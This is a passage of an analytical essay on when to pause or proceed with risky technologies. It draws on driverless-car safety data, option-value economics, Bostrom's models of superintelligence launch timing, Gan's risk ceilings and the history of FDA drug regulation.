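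General-purpose models are harder to contain. Kaivanto points out that they have careless and malicious users as well as careful ones, and that people can run some models on their own computers in any country. A trial that admits one user in a hundred may reduce the harm from ordinary mistakes a hundredfold. But if a single malicious user is enough to build a weapon, the trial reduces the harm from weapons by much less. A sandbox is therefore better suited to a diagnostic tool built on a general-purpose model than to the model itself.

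### Driverless cars and the human baseline

Driverless cars are a useful test of the method because human drivers provide a measurable baseline. In *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research organisation, estimated the effect of waiting for nearly perfect cars. In one of their 500 scenarios, Americans can buy driverless cars from 2020, when the cars are 10% safer than the average driver. The cars become about 90% safer by 2035 and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In another scenario, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect, and the cars save 580,000 lives by 2070. Delay would therefore lead to about 520,000 more deaths.

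The benefit of starting early comes partly from an assumption that cars improve faster when they drive more. Kalra and Groves found that early introduction saved more lives in the long run in every scenario they tried, but each scenario also took the cars' safety at launch as known. In terms of the stopping threshold, they set *p* at zero. They recognised the gap themselves, since nobody then had an accepted way to tell whether a given car was safer than a person. Kalra also thought that a backlash after a crash could halt the industry, and suggested a standard somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. (Her husband ran a driverless-car company at the time, though RAND states that he had no influence on the work.)

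In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) found that only 11% of the Americans they surveyed would ride in a driverless car 10% safer than the average driver. The median respondent believed that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did, and people who rated their own driving more highly demanded safer cars. A good driver can sensibly refuse a car that is only slightly better than average, so the mistake is largely in people's view of their own driving. But some respondents also held machines to a higher standard. They were less willing to ride in a driverless car than with a human driver when both were 75% or 90% safer than average.

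In *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, Liu, Wang and Vincent asked separate groups in China and South Korea what death rates they would accept from driverless cars and from ordinary ones. Their answers implied that driverless cars should be four to five times as safe. Taken literally, this means one death caused by a machine counts as much as four or five caused by people, which is more than twice the weight people usually give to losses.

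There are reasons not to take it literally. Half of the South Korean participants would accept ordinary cars only if they killed no more than about one person in 100,000 a year, but the country's death rate was more than eight times that. People evidently tolerate risks that they reject in a questionnaire. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues told Chinese students that a driverless car was exactly as safe as the average driver. The students trusted it less than a taxi driver with the same record, which explained why they were less willing to accept the risk. They may have doubted that the car was that safe. If so, they disagreed about *p* rather than giving extra weight to harm from machines.

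The choice of comparison also matters. *Derivation of harmonised high-level safety requirements for self-driving cars using railway experience* starts from a survey whose respondents wanted driverless cars to be as safe as trains or planes. That is a reasonable goal, but a passenger who gives up a driverless taxi will often travel in a car with a human driver instead. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) notes that researchers usually ask people how risky they find driverless cars, and seldom how risky they find the human drivers around them.

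Waymo's safety record can now be compared with these demands. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports that they had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers would have had over the same distance, or about 180 instead of 1,020. The reduction was 65% in Los Angeles and 90% in San Francisco. Overall, there were 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. By the injury-crash figures, the cars are between five and six times as safe as human drivers, which is more than the participants in China and South Korea asked for.

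Waymo has an obvious interest in these results, but it uses public crash reports so that others can check them. It also raises the human injury figure to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74%. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports similar findings from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an independent research body. Over about 50 million miles, the IIHS found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. The evidence is now strong enough that a general ban on Waymo's cars on city streets would be a mistaken stop, at least as far as crashes are concerned.

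That conclusion doesn't extend to other companies. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* explains that they have to report crashes but not mileage, and they don't publish mileage voluntarily, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. For anyone relying on public data, d′ for their cars is close to zero. Requiring them to publish their mileage would impose little burden and make later decisions much better.

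Waymo's figures also leave out freeways, an important kind of road, because its human benchmark excludes them. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an imminent hazard to public safety. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that cars had repeatedly driven into active work zones and that one had tried to pass a police traffic break. Three entered the same kind of closure on Route 101 on 5 November, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The order covers only California, but Waymo then stopped freeway rides across the country, its second such halt of the year.

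Waymo's excellent safety record comes from a comparison with driving on city streets, but the incidents happened on freeways, where speeds are higher and road workers are exposed. The record is therefore weak support for the charge of loss aversion that a critic could make against officials for restricting the company. The problem had also come back after an earlier halt, and cars that run the same software can repeat the same mistake. Because the restriction still lets Waymo carry passengers on city streets, it would do much less harm than a general ban if it turned out to be a mistake.

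The ban could still be a mistake, because some passengers will now use the freeway with a human driver, who may be more likely to crash. California could check its decision by comparing Waymo's freeway crashes with those of human drivers, including crashes in work zones. If Waymo's cars proved safer overall, officials would need another reason to keep the ban, such as a danger to road workers that isn't visible in the average.

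### Why the method cannot settle disputes about frontier AI

Frontier AI has no equivalent of a crash rate for the outcomes people fear most. Kaivanto acknowledges that opposing interest groups will dispute the costs and probabilities even for more ordinary products. For frontier AI, estimates of *p* and *L* differ by orders of magnitude. If *B* stays at 100 and *L* rises from 1,000 to 1,000,000, the stopping threshold falls from 9.1% to 0.01%.

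When two people's estimates of a risk are far apart, accusing the other side of loss aversion misses most of the disagreement. Suppose Ana thinks a new model has a 5% chance of causing a loss of 1,000,000, while Ben thinks it has a 0.1% chance of causing a loss of 1,000. Ana wants to stop and Ben wants to go ahead, and each is right given their own estimates. Ben would still go ahead if he counted losses double, and Ana would still stop if she counted them at half their size.

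Ana and Ben can find the source of their disagreement by swapping one estimate at a time. If Ben accepts Ana's 5% but keeps his own estimate of the loss, he still goes ahead, with an expected gain of 45. If he keeps his 0.1% but accepts her estimate of the loss, he stops, because the expected loss of 1,000 is about ten times the expected benefit. Agreeing on the probability would therefore change neither decision. They need to discuss how bad a failure could be, and in particular whether people could contain it and recover. Nobody has observed a failure of the kind Ana fears, so more arithmetic won't settle that question.

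## Deciding whether to wait, and for how long

Ana and Ben disagree about how bad a failure would be, but both might wait if waiting would show which of them is right. The stopping threshold doesn't account for waiting, because it compares going ahead only with stopping for good. Option value is what people gain by keeping a choice open until they know more.

### What a delay has to teach

A town that floods a valley to make a reservoir can't get the valley back, but if it waits, it can still flood the valley next year. According to *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed in 1974 that a society that expects to learn more should lean towards the decision it can reverse, even if it is indifferent to risk. A preference for waiting therefore doesn't have to come from loss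 aversion or attachment to the status quo.

In the earlier example, a technology has a 5% chance of being unsafe. It brings a benefit of 100 units if it is safe and a loss of 1,000 if it is unsafe. Suppose the developer can wait a year for test results, but waiting reduces the benefit by 20 units.

| Choice | Result if safe (95%) | Result if unsafe (5%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead now | +100 | −1,000 | +45 |
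| Wait, and the tests reveal the truth | +80 | 0 | +76 |
| Wait, and the tests reveal nothing | +80 | −1,000 | +26 |

If the tests catch a share *c* of unsafe technologies and never raise a false alarm, waiting is worth 26 + 50*c*, which is more than 45 only if *c* is above 38%. If the tests do raise false alarms, each percentage point of safe technologies wrongly stopped lowers the value of waiting by 0.76 units. Tests that catch 60% of unsafe technologies are still worth waiting for if they wrongly stop 10% of safe ones, but not if they wrongly stop 15%.

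Waiting can also be worthwhile if it makes the technology safer. In this example, even without tests, a year's delay for safety work is justified if the work lowers the chance of harm from 5% to below 3.2%. People who propose a delay have to say what they expect to learn or improve and how likely they are to succeed, because a year in which nobody learns or fixes anything loses 19 units.

Option value is also a reason not to stop permanently. If the chance of harm is 15%, going ahead loses 65 units on average, so stopping is better than going ahead. But waiting for perfect tests gains 68 units on average, and waiting is better than stopping as long as the tests catch more than 55% of unsafe technologies. Supporters of a permanent ban therefore have to explain why no practical test could catch that many, or why testing itself would be too dangerous.

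All of this assumes that people can undo a decision to wait but not a decision to go ahead. The assumption holds well for a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights. It holds less well for a company that runs the model on its own computers, because the company could learn from a limited release and still withdraw the model. Waiting can also be irreversible, for example if a rival takes a lead that the developer can't close.

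### When better science is a reason to act sooner

People often say that scientists will soon know more. Some conclude that governments should act now, others that governments should wait. Gollier and colleagues worked out when each conclusion follows. In their model, people consume a good that may be toxic over two periods, and the damage depends on how much has built up, as with carbon dioxide or asbestos. Before the second period, researchers publish better estimates of how toxic the good is.

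The prospect of those estimates gives people reasons both to wait and to act in the first period. They could "learn then act", because giving up something that may prove harmless would be wasteful. Or they could "act then learn", because the news may be terrible, and a society that has already consumed a lot would then have to cut back much more.

Which effect is larger depends on people's attitude to risk. Economists measure risk aversion as *A* = −*v*″/*v*′ and prudence, the tendency to save more when the future becomes riskier, as *P* = −*v*‴/*v*″, where *v* is the function that turns consumption into well-being. Gollier and colleagues proved that better information justifies more precaution now only if *P* is greater than 2*A*. For the most common form of *v*, with relative risk aversion γ and consumption *x*, *A* is γ/*x* and *P* is (γ + 1)/*x*, so the condition holds only when γ is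 less than 1.

Someone with a γ of exactly 1 doesn't care whether they take a bet with an even chance of doubling or halving their consumption. The condition holds only for people with a lower γ, who would happily take that bet, which is surprising because they are less cautious. The reason is that better information improves the future on average, and more risk-averse people respond by sacrificing less today. Published estimates of γ run from 0.1 to 100, so nobody can assume the condition holds.

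Irreversibility adds a separate reason for restraint. In a numerical example with a γ of 0.5, better information cuts first-period consumption from 10 units to 4 if people can remove the toxic stock later, and to less than 2 if they can't. With a γ of 2, better information increases consumption if people can remove the stock, and may increase or reduce it if they can't. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* reports that the case for keeping options open holds more widely than economists generally recognise, but fails when people strongly resist shifting consumption from one period to another.

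Precaution can be irreversible too. Gollier and colleagues cite Charles Kolstad's model of pollution control, in which early precaution is less attractive because a society that invests heavily can't get its money back if it later learns that the damage is low. A treaty or a new agency set up to enforce a pause on AI might be similarly hard to undo.

The simple reservoir argument fits a single decision, such as whether to publish a dangerous model. The toxic good is a better comparison for the gradual spread of AI through hospitals, banks and power grids, where each year of adoption adds to what could go wrong. In that case, expecting to know more next year isn't enough to decide whether to slow down. People who favor slowing down for that reason should also argue that adoption is hard to reverse, which is usually the stronger part of their case.

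### The cost of delay in lives

In the example above, waiting gives up 20 units of benefit. If part of that benefit is medical, some of the people who would have gained from it die during the delay, and their deaths are as irreversible as any harm from AI. Bostrom builds his paper on the timing of superintelligence around this fact. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and he thinks superintelligence could cure the diseases and ageing that kill most of them.

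Bostrom compares the decision to surgery for a patient with advanced heart disease. On any one day, the patient will probably survive without an operation, but the risk accumulates over the months. The operation concentrates the risk into a few hours and offers many healthy years if it succeeds. Bostrom prefers this to the common comparison with Russian roulette because the patient has no safe option, whereas a player who refuses to pull the trigger is safe.

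His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left. After a successful launch, medicine would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy person in their early twenties, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, it raises average life expectancy when

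(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any *x* below 97%. If success would raise life expectancy only to 60 years, the limit is 33%. The full formula also allows for quality of life:

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁)/(*q*₁ × *m*₀)

Here *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before launch and after a successful launch, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ are the quality of life before and after. If people then had 60 years left to live and each year was twice as good, the limit would be 67%.

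The gap between 33% and 97% comes entirely from a guess about future medicine. A reader who accepts the surgery comparison but doubts that anyone will live for centuries should therefore tolerate far less risk than the 97% suggests. The comparison is useful for correcting arguments that treat the present as free of danger. But a patient accepts the risk of surgery only for themselves, whereas a decision to go ahead with frontier AI would impose the risk on everyone.

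### How long to wait for safety research

The heart patient may also ask whether a better surgeon will be available next year. In Bostrom's timing model, safety research removes a fixed proportion of the risk of catastrophe each year. People who wait benefit from this, but some of them die of ordinary causes in the meantime. If *r* is the rate at which the risk shrinks, his formula for the best launch date amounts to launching once the risk has fallen to

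(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*)

At that point, the gain from a little more safety research equals the loss from deaths during the wait. The next table applies the formula to a system with a 50% chance of killing everyone if launched today.

| Share of the remaining risk removed each year | Launch once the risk is no higher than | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None |
| 5% | 32% | 8.8 years |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years |
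| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years |

Both very slow and very fast progress on safety favour an early launch. When progress is slow, waiting reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime. When it is fast, researchers soon remove most of the risk, so waiting longer adds little. The longest waits are justified when progress is moderate. With an initial risk of 5%, waiting is worthwhile only if researchers can remove more than about a third of the remaining risk each year.

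In the model, it is never best to launch if the initial risk is extremely high and safety research makes no progress. Otherwise the best wait is usually short, and the risk at launch can be very large. With progress of 5% a year, the best plan on these assumptions is to launch with a 32% chance of human extinction.

The results change when people care less about the distant future. Bostrom tries a discount rate of 3% a year, which makes a year of life a century from now worth about a twentieth of a year today. The centuries of extra life then count for much less, while the danger of dying soon counts almost in full. This lowers the highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching from 97% to 44%, and raises the wait in the second row of the table from 8.8 years to about 15. But discounting can also favour an early launch if life after success would be much better as well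 as longer, because impatient people want that better life to begin soon.

Risk aversion also lengthens the wait. Few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once, although it leaves their average remaining years unchanged. When Bostrom includes a relative risk aversion of 0.26, a typical value from health economics, the waits grow and the risk at launch falls somewhat. This value would satisfy Gollier and colleagues' condition, but it measures risk aversion over years of life, not over consumption.

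The best launch date also differs from person to person. People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so out of self-interest they should generally want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. Bostrom adds that giving extra weight to the worst-off when setting policy would also favor an earlier launch. A healthy 30-year-old who thinks a ten-year delay is obviously prudent should check whether they think so because they are likely to survive it.

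### A short pause once the system exists

Safety research may progress unevenly. Before anyone has built artificial general intelligence (AGI), researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once one exists, they can examine it directly, run it in a closed environment and use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects this to bring a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fairly fast progress, and then a slowdown as the easier problems run out.

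This is why he advises moving quickly to AGI and then pausing. In most of his scenarios, the best pause lasts from a few months to a few years. It can even be worth speeding up the early stage to reach the productive period sooner. In one case where AGI would arrive in five years by default, the best plan is to launch it after 1.3 years.

The recommendation depends on a burst of safety progress that nobody has observed. It also requires developers to stop late, when the pressure to continue may be strongest. Someone who doubts they would stop has reason to want an earlier pause, even if researchers would learn less from each month of it.

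Death rates could also change while people wait. Systems close to AGI might help people make new weapons, which would make a long pause more dangerous. A breakthrough against ageing would make it less dangerous. Bostrom calculates that if people became confident that a treatment would cut age-related decline by 90% within five years, a 50-year wait for safety research would lead to fewer deaths than a ten-year wait would today. This gives people who want a long delay a reason to fund research on ageing that doesn't require AGI.

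His most elaborate model adds safety tests. In it, the new system's chance of causing a catastrophe is unknown but equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Researchers run a new test each time their work has removed another fifth of the risk. A system's chance of failing a test equals its chance of causing a catastrophe, so one with a 20% chance of catastrophe fails 20% of the time.

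The average risk starts at 50%. Leaving aside the safety work between tests, one pass lowers the estimate to about 20%, two passes to 12%, and one failure raises it to 80%. The tests are therefore good at exposing a terrible system but poor at distinguishing a risk of 10% from one of 20%. With tests, the best plan is for developers to launch soon if the results are good and keep working if they aren't, instead of fixing a date in advance. Bostrom notes that the tests are valuable only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results.

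A rule also protects against endless postponement. Bostrom worries that people could keep putting off the launch of AGI, like a swimmer at the edge of cold water who thinks "not yet" every minute. This doesn't happen in his equations because the rule sets a level of risk at which to launch, and the remaining wait shrinks as the risk falls. People who ask for a delay can do the same by stating in advance what result would end it.

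### Objections to Bostrom's model

The most far-reaching objection is that the calculations count only people who are alive now. Extinction would also prevent future generations from being born, which many people regard as a much greater loss than the deaths of everyone alive today. Bostrom himself showed in a 2003 paper that, once future people count, even a very long delay can be best if it lowers the risk of extinction. He therefore reaches nearly opposite conclusions from two moral starting points, and no discovery about AI could show which starting point is correct.

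In an online discussion of the paper, he replied that he was examining one moral view at a time and had studied the other in earlier work. He also noted that governments spend far more on present citizens than on people who might live in the distant future. That is true, but governments still give future people some weight. For example, they plan for nuclear waste that will stay dangerous for centuries. A person who gives future generations even modest weight has a reason to favor longer waits than those in his tables.

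Another objection builds on a footnote in which Bostrom writes that the risk in his formula can also stand for the share of people expected to die. Suppose a launch would certainly kill 97% of humanity and let the other 3% live for 1,400 years. Average remaining life would rise from 40 years to 42, so the launch would be an improvement by the formula, though most people would call it mass murder. A critic in the same discussion added that a 97% chance of killing everyone is arguably worse than certainly killing 97% of people, because the survivors could at least carry on human life.

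He replied that the simple model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, not how much risk is acceptable, and that the later models add considerations it leaves out. He also suggested that killing people by lottery may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the numbers are the same, and that the lottery would leave the survivors far better off than the victims.

The first part of the reply is fair, though the same objection applies to the later models at lower percentages, such as the 32% in the table. The appeal to letting technology advance is less convincing. It might excuse a government that fails to forbid a launch, but not the developer, who acts by launching the system. It also weakens the argument from daily deaths, because if killing is worse than letting die, deaths from old age during a pause count for less than deaths caused by a machine.

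In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Häggström objects that Bostrom measures well-being and ignores what people want. He guesses that most people would refuse to accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. He has no survey to support this, but some of Bostrom's own evidence points the same way. In a study of hospital patients over 80, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. Bostrom cites the study to show that old people value their lives, but it also suggests that people are slow to make the kind of trade his model requires, giving up time they have for a better life.

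Häggström also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. He concedes that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, so he proposes requiring the agreement of a solid majority of the world's people. This is a demanding standard, and supporters of going ahead might reply that nobody asked the dying to agree to a delay either. But the two cases aren't quite alike, because most people would die eventually without superintelligence, while a developer who launches it exposes them to a new, avoidable danger.

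His remaining charge is that Bostrom has left himself a defense. Readers will remember the striking comparison with surgery, but if anyone objects that the conclusion is reckless, Bostrom can answer that he was only working out what one moral view implies. Bostrom's title does refer to existing people, and his paper states that the analysis doesn't by itself support any policy. Still, the warning is useful in debates about a pause, where anyone who uses the surgery comparison should say whether future generations count and how long they expect people to live after a successful launch.

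### Promising both a risk limit and a deadline

Governments may not be free to wait as long as a model implies they should, because a rival could catch up. They may want to promise both that AI will never exceed a certain level of danger and that safety measures won't delay its development too long. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) shows that they can keep both promises only if safety research is productive enough.

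Gan models a company that divides its computing power among serving customers, making AI more capable and making it safer. The period he studies runs from an AI that can fully automate software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts at almost everything, and lasts 18 months at full speed. A risk ceiling limits the chance of catastrophe in any month, and a deadline allows each stage of progress to arrive at most 12 months late.

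Without any safety research, the danger of merely having the final model would be 57 times what the ceiling allows, so researchers would have to halve it 5.8 times. At the productivity Gan uses as his reference, and with all the company's computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes at least 17.2 months. The company has 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12 that the deadline allows. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the reference (17.2/30), no plan can keep both promises.

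Keeping both promises in practice takes more than that, because the company also has to develop the AI. In Gan's plan, the company first puts all its computing power into safety research for a year and doesn't make its models more capable. By then its computing power has grown fourfold, so it can repeat the original course of development with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety. This plan keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as the reference. Between 57% and 69%, Gan doesn't know whether any plan would work.

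Under this plan, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. The 8% figure is based on safety research being only just productive enough. At the reference productivity, the chance falls to 2%. Customers lose 13% of the value of the AI services they would have received over five years, including everything in the first 30 months. The loss is only 13% mainly because AI services grow so quickly at full speed that the first two years account for only about 7% of the five-year value.

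The plan relies on the company's computing power continuing to double every six months, which Gan acknowledges he takes as given. But a company with no customers for two and a half years would struggle to pay for new chips. Gan's 13% also covers lost services but not the deaths that more capable AI might have prevented, which Bostrom includes in the harm of waiting.

Better evidence about safety research would let a government keep the promises while giving up fewer services. If it could rule out research productivity below the reference, the plan of this kind with the smallest loss of services would need only 7.5 months of learning and would give up 4.1% of five-year services. The chance of catastrophe would again be 8%. Measuring how much safety research reduces danger is therefore valuable to both supporters and opponents of a pause.

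Several of the inputs are judgments, not measurements. They come from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress:

- Full-speed development over this period takes 18 months.
- It carries a 75% chance of catastrophe.
- Strict safety rules would lower that chance to 40%. Gan derives his reference productivity from this figure.
- A rival would need about a year to catch up.

Gan chose other inputs for illustration, such as how quickly extra computing power stops helping safety research, and he says his numbers are not estimates. Other people's estimates of the danger are much lower than his figures, and he cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put it at 5% to 10%. His results don't change if the ceiling falls in proportion to the danger. But if every danger were a tenth as large and the ceiling stayed the same, the minimum productivity would fall from 57% of the reference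 to about 25%.

The ceiling is also less strict than it sounds. It allows each of three companies a danger of about 1.6% a month. If the danger stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months, the total chance of catastrophe would be 77%, slightly higher than at full speed. The plan does much better only because the danger stays well below the ceiling most of the time. A government that wants to limit the total risk should therefore cap it directly.

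### Whether to pause early or late

Gan's plan puts the pause at the beginning of the dangerous period, while Bostrom's puts it near the end. The plans differ partly because they rest on different assumptions about safety research. In Gan's main scenario, lessons from early models apply fully to later ones, and a one-year pause works best at the start. If safety research became three times as productive along the way and half of the early lessons stopped being useful, the pause would work best after about nine months. Either change alone would barely affect the best starting time.

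Bostrom and Gan also treat the waiting period differently. In Bostrom's main calculations, a finished but undeployed system adds no danger, and people die only at the usual rate. Gan assumes that a capable model is dangerous for as long as it is running. In his scenario, three-quarters of the danger comes in the last three months of development, and a late pause may prolong people's exposure to a very dangerous model. With safety research at its usual level, a pause that begins after about month 16 does more harm than good.

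Pausing early is more attractive than pausing late if developers can't keep a new system securely contained while they study it, or if today's safety research will still apply to much stronger models. Researchers can investigate both questions now, for example by checking whether safety methods developed on one generation of models still work on the next.

In Gan's model, too, extra time does little good by itself. If safety research achieved nothing, some ways of slowing development would increase the danger, because people would be exposed to each risky model for longer. For example, a rule that moves computing power from capability research to customers and safety would then raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

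### What other economic models change

In a 2024 paper, as Bostrom summarises it, Charles Jones asks how long a society should run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra wealth stops making people better off. If each further doubling of income adds little to well-being, growth can't justify much risk. People should accept considerably more risk if AI also saves lives.

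Growiec and Prettner (2026) reach a more cautious conclusion in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They find that a planner acting for humanity would pay a great deal to reduce even a small chance of extinction, and might prefer not to build transformative AI at all if some of that chance remained. That preference reverses only if well-being can grow without limit as people become richer, and even then the planner would pay heavily for safety. Anyone who argues for going ahead because AI could create enormous wealth should therefore explain why people who already have plenty would gain so much from having more.

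According to *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024) assume that society learns about a technology's dangers as time passes, so waiting is informative. Other economists assume instead that people learn only by using the technology, so they would learn nothing during a complete halt. Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for both kinds of learning, since some side effects appear only when many people use a technology and others only after several years.

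Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit. The regulator caps how far a company can scale up its technology in each period and adjusts the cap as evidence arrives. The company may know more than the regulator, and it may suffer less from failures or gain more from success than society does. Koh and Sanguanmoo proved that this cap gives the best guaranteed result across all the ways the company might learn and all such preferences. Because these preferences make the company keen to expand, it will stay below the limit only if it has a good reason, such as private evidence of danger, and society then benefits from its restraint.

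The cap has another advantage over a fixed plan. Among the policies with this guarantee, it is the only one a regulator would never later have reason to replace with a better one. A pause that a government will probably lift early lacks this property, because companies can prepare for its end.

Koh and Sanguanmoo consider the 2023 call for a pause premature in hindsight, because stronger models had not caused significant harm and developers had learned a great deal by building them. This is some evidence that learning by doing worked, but a technology with a 5% chance of disaster would also turn out well 19 times out of 20. Their proof does not establish where the limit should be. To set it, a regulator needs to estimate how dangerous the technology is at each scale and how much the next step would reveal.

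## Checking the institution: safety regimes that slowed useful technology

In the models of waiting, the regulator weighs gains and losses as society does. Real officials also think about their careers and critics, which can make an agency too cautious even when nobody in it reasons badly. Institutional conservatism is an organisation's tendency to refuse or delay because people blame it for approvals that go wrong but not for lost benefits. Critics of regulation usually illustrate it with medicines, nuclear power and genetically engineered crops. All three provide evidence of it, but that evidence is more mixed than the critics tend to admit.

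### Why careful officials refuse too much

Suppose a drug agency approves a medicine that kills 50 people. Doctors can trace the deaths to the drug, the families know what happened, and journalists can find out who signed the approval. Now suppose the agency spends two extra years studying a medicine that would have saved 5,000 people. Those patients die of the disease they already had. Nobody can tell which of them the drug would have saved, so no family has grounds to complain, even though the delay caused a hundred times as many deaths.

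Unequal blame can greatly lower the stopping threshold, which was 9.1% in the earlier example, with a benefit of 100 units and a loss of 1,000. An official who gets the full blame for a loss but only half the blame for a forgone benefit has a personal threshold of 50/1,050, or 4.8%, the same as someone who counts losses double. If the official gets only a tenth of the blame for a forgone benefit, the threshold drops to 1%. This official would refuse a technology with a 5% risk, though society should accept it, and would look from outside like someone who counts losses ten times. Teaching the official about loss aversion wouldn't help, because the official has made no mistake. The decision would change only if people changed what they blame officials for.

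Experience makes the problem worse. An agency learns from the injuries caused by harmful products it approved, but it rarely finds out that it was wrong to block a good product, because a product that never reaches the market produces no data. After some decades, its files contain many mistaken approvals and hardly any mistaken rejections, so a sensible newcomer who reads them will conclude that the agency should be stricter.

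If this account is right, agencies should speed up when the victims of delay become visible, and sometimes they have. In October 1988, AIDS patients and their supporters surrounded the headquarters of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to demand faster access to drugs. The same month, the FDA issued special rules for drugs against life-threatening illnesses. Deaths are also more visible when many happen at once. *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany* (Toulouse School of Economics, 2020) notes that road accidents kill more than 3,000 people a year in France but provoke less emotion than plane and train crashes, which kill far fewer.

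Blame can also push an agency towards approval. A company with a pending application can complain about delay, and a minister may want the jobs the company promises. The asymmetry in blame is therefore a reason to check an agency's decisions, and the check has to examine their effects.

### The American drug law of 1962

Until 1962, a company that wanted to sell a new drug in the United States had to show the FDA that it was safe, and a review took about seven months. After the thalidomide disaster, Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which also required proof that the drug worked. The economist Sam Peltzman examined the law's effects in 1973. *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), a critique of the FDA, describes his work as the first serious cost-benefit study of the agency.

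Peltzman compared the years before and after the law. Companies introduced an average of 42 new chemical entities (drugs with a single active ingredient that nobody had sold before) a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. According to a sympathetic summary in Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), he concluded that the law had doubled the cost of developing a drug and weakened competition, which added $50 million a year to drug prices. He put the net cost at $300–400 million a year, in sickness and death that the missing drugs could have prevented.

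A law against useless drugs should reduce the number of new drugs, so a decline is not in itself a loss. Peltzman's conclusion therefore also depends on his finding that the share of ineffective drugs did not fall. He inferred this largely from sales after launch, reasoning that doctors would stop prescribing drugs that didn't work. But doctors can prescribe a useless drug for years without noticing, which is why Congress wanted trials. The FDA had experts review the drugs it had approved before 1962, when it required evidence only of safety, and eventually classed nearly a third of them as ineffective.

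A before-and-after comparison also can't separate the law's effects from those of other changes. New combinations of existing drugs had already dropped from 352 a year in 1955–58 to 239 in 1959–62, so the law does not explain all of that decline. The decline in new chemical entities is stronger evidence that the law had an effect, because their number was still rising slightly before it, to 44 a year, and fell to 17 a year in the four years after. But thalidomide would probably have made companies more careful even without the law. Economists who compared the United States with Britain found that drug research had become less productive in both countries, but more so in the United States.

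McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) quickly disputed Peltzman's study in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, a comment published in the same journal. A 1977 essay on the website of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes the policy community's reception of such studies as "exceedingly chilly". Another Cato Institute account estimates that by 1976 a new drug cost $24 million to develop, 10 to 20 times as much as in the early 1960s. Peltzman attributed only a doubling of the cost to the law, so blaming regulation for the whole increase goes well beyond his evidence.

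*Peltzman Revisited* returns to the question with two recent episodes. After Congress made it easier for generic drugs to enter the market in 2017, more companies entered and prices fell. The gain to consumers outweighed the loss of some innovation. The fast approval of Covid vaccines in 2020 brought enormous net benefits by improving health and helping the economy recover. These results support faster approval where delay does great harm, but they provide little evidence about ordinary years, when no pandemic is killing thousands of people a day.

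The 1962 law very probably delayed some good drugs or kept them from patients. Whether it did more harm than good depends on how many useless drugs it also kept out, and Peltzman's method of counting those is the weakest part of his study.

### An error rate for each disease

A drug regulator can approve a useless drug or reject an effective one. By convention, a clinical trial may have at most a 2.5% chance of passing a useless drug. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated what that chance should be for 25 of the deadliest diseases in the United States. An earlier version, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, sets out the method in detail:

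1. Estimate the cost per patient of rejecting a drug that works. This is the severity of the disease: deaths plus years lived with disability, divided by deaths plus the number of people who have the disease. Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05.
2. Estimate the cost per patient of approving a useless drug with side effects. National figures on harm from medical treatment give 0.07.
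3. Assume an even chance that the drug works.
4. Add the cost of the trial itself. Some participants take a useless drug, and a larger trial makes everyone else wait longer for a good one.
5. Choose the number of patients and the pass mark that make the expected total cost as low as possible.

For a trial of a given size, the best pass mark is

*d*/2 − ln(*c*₂/*c*₁)/*d*

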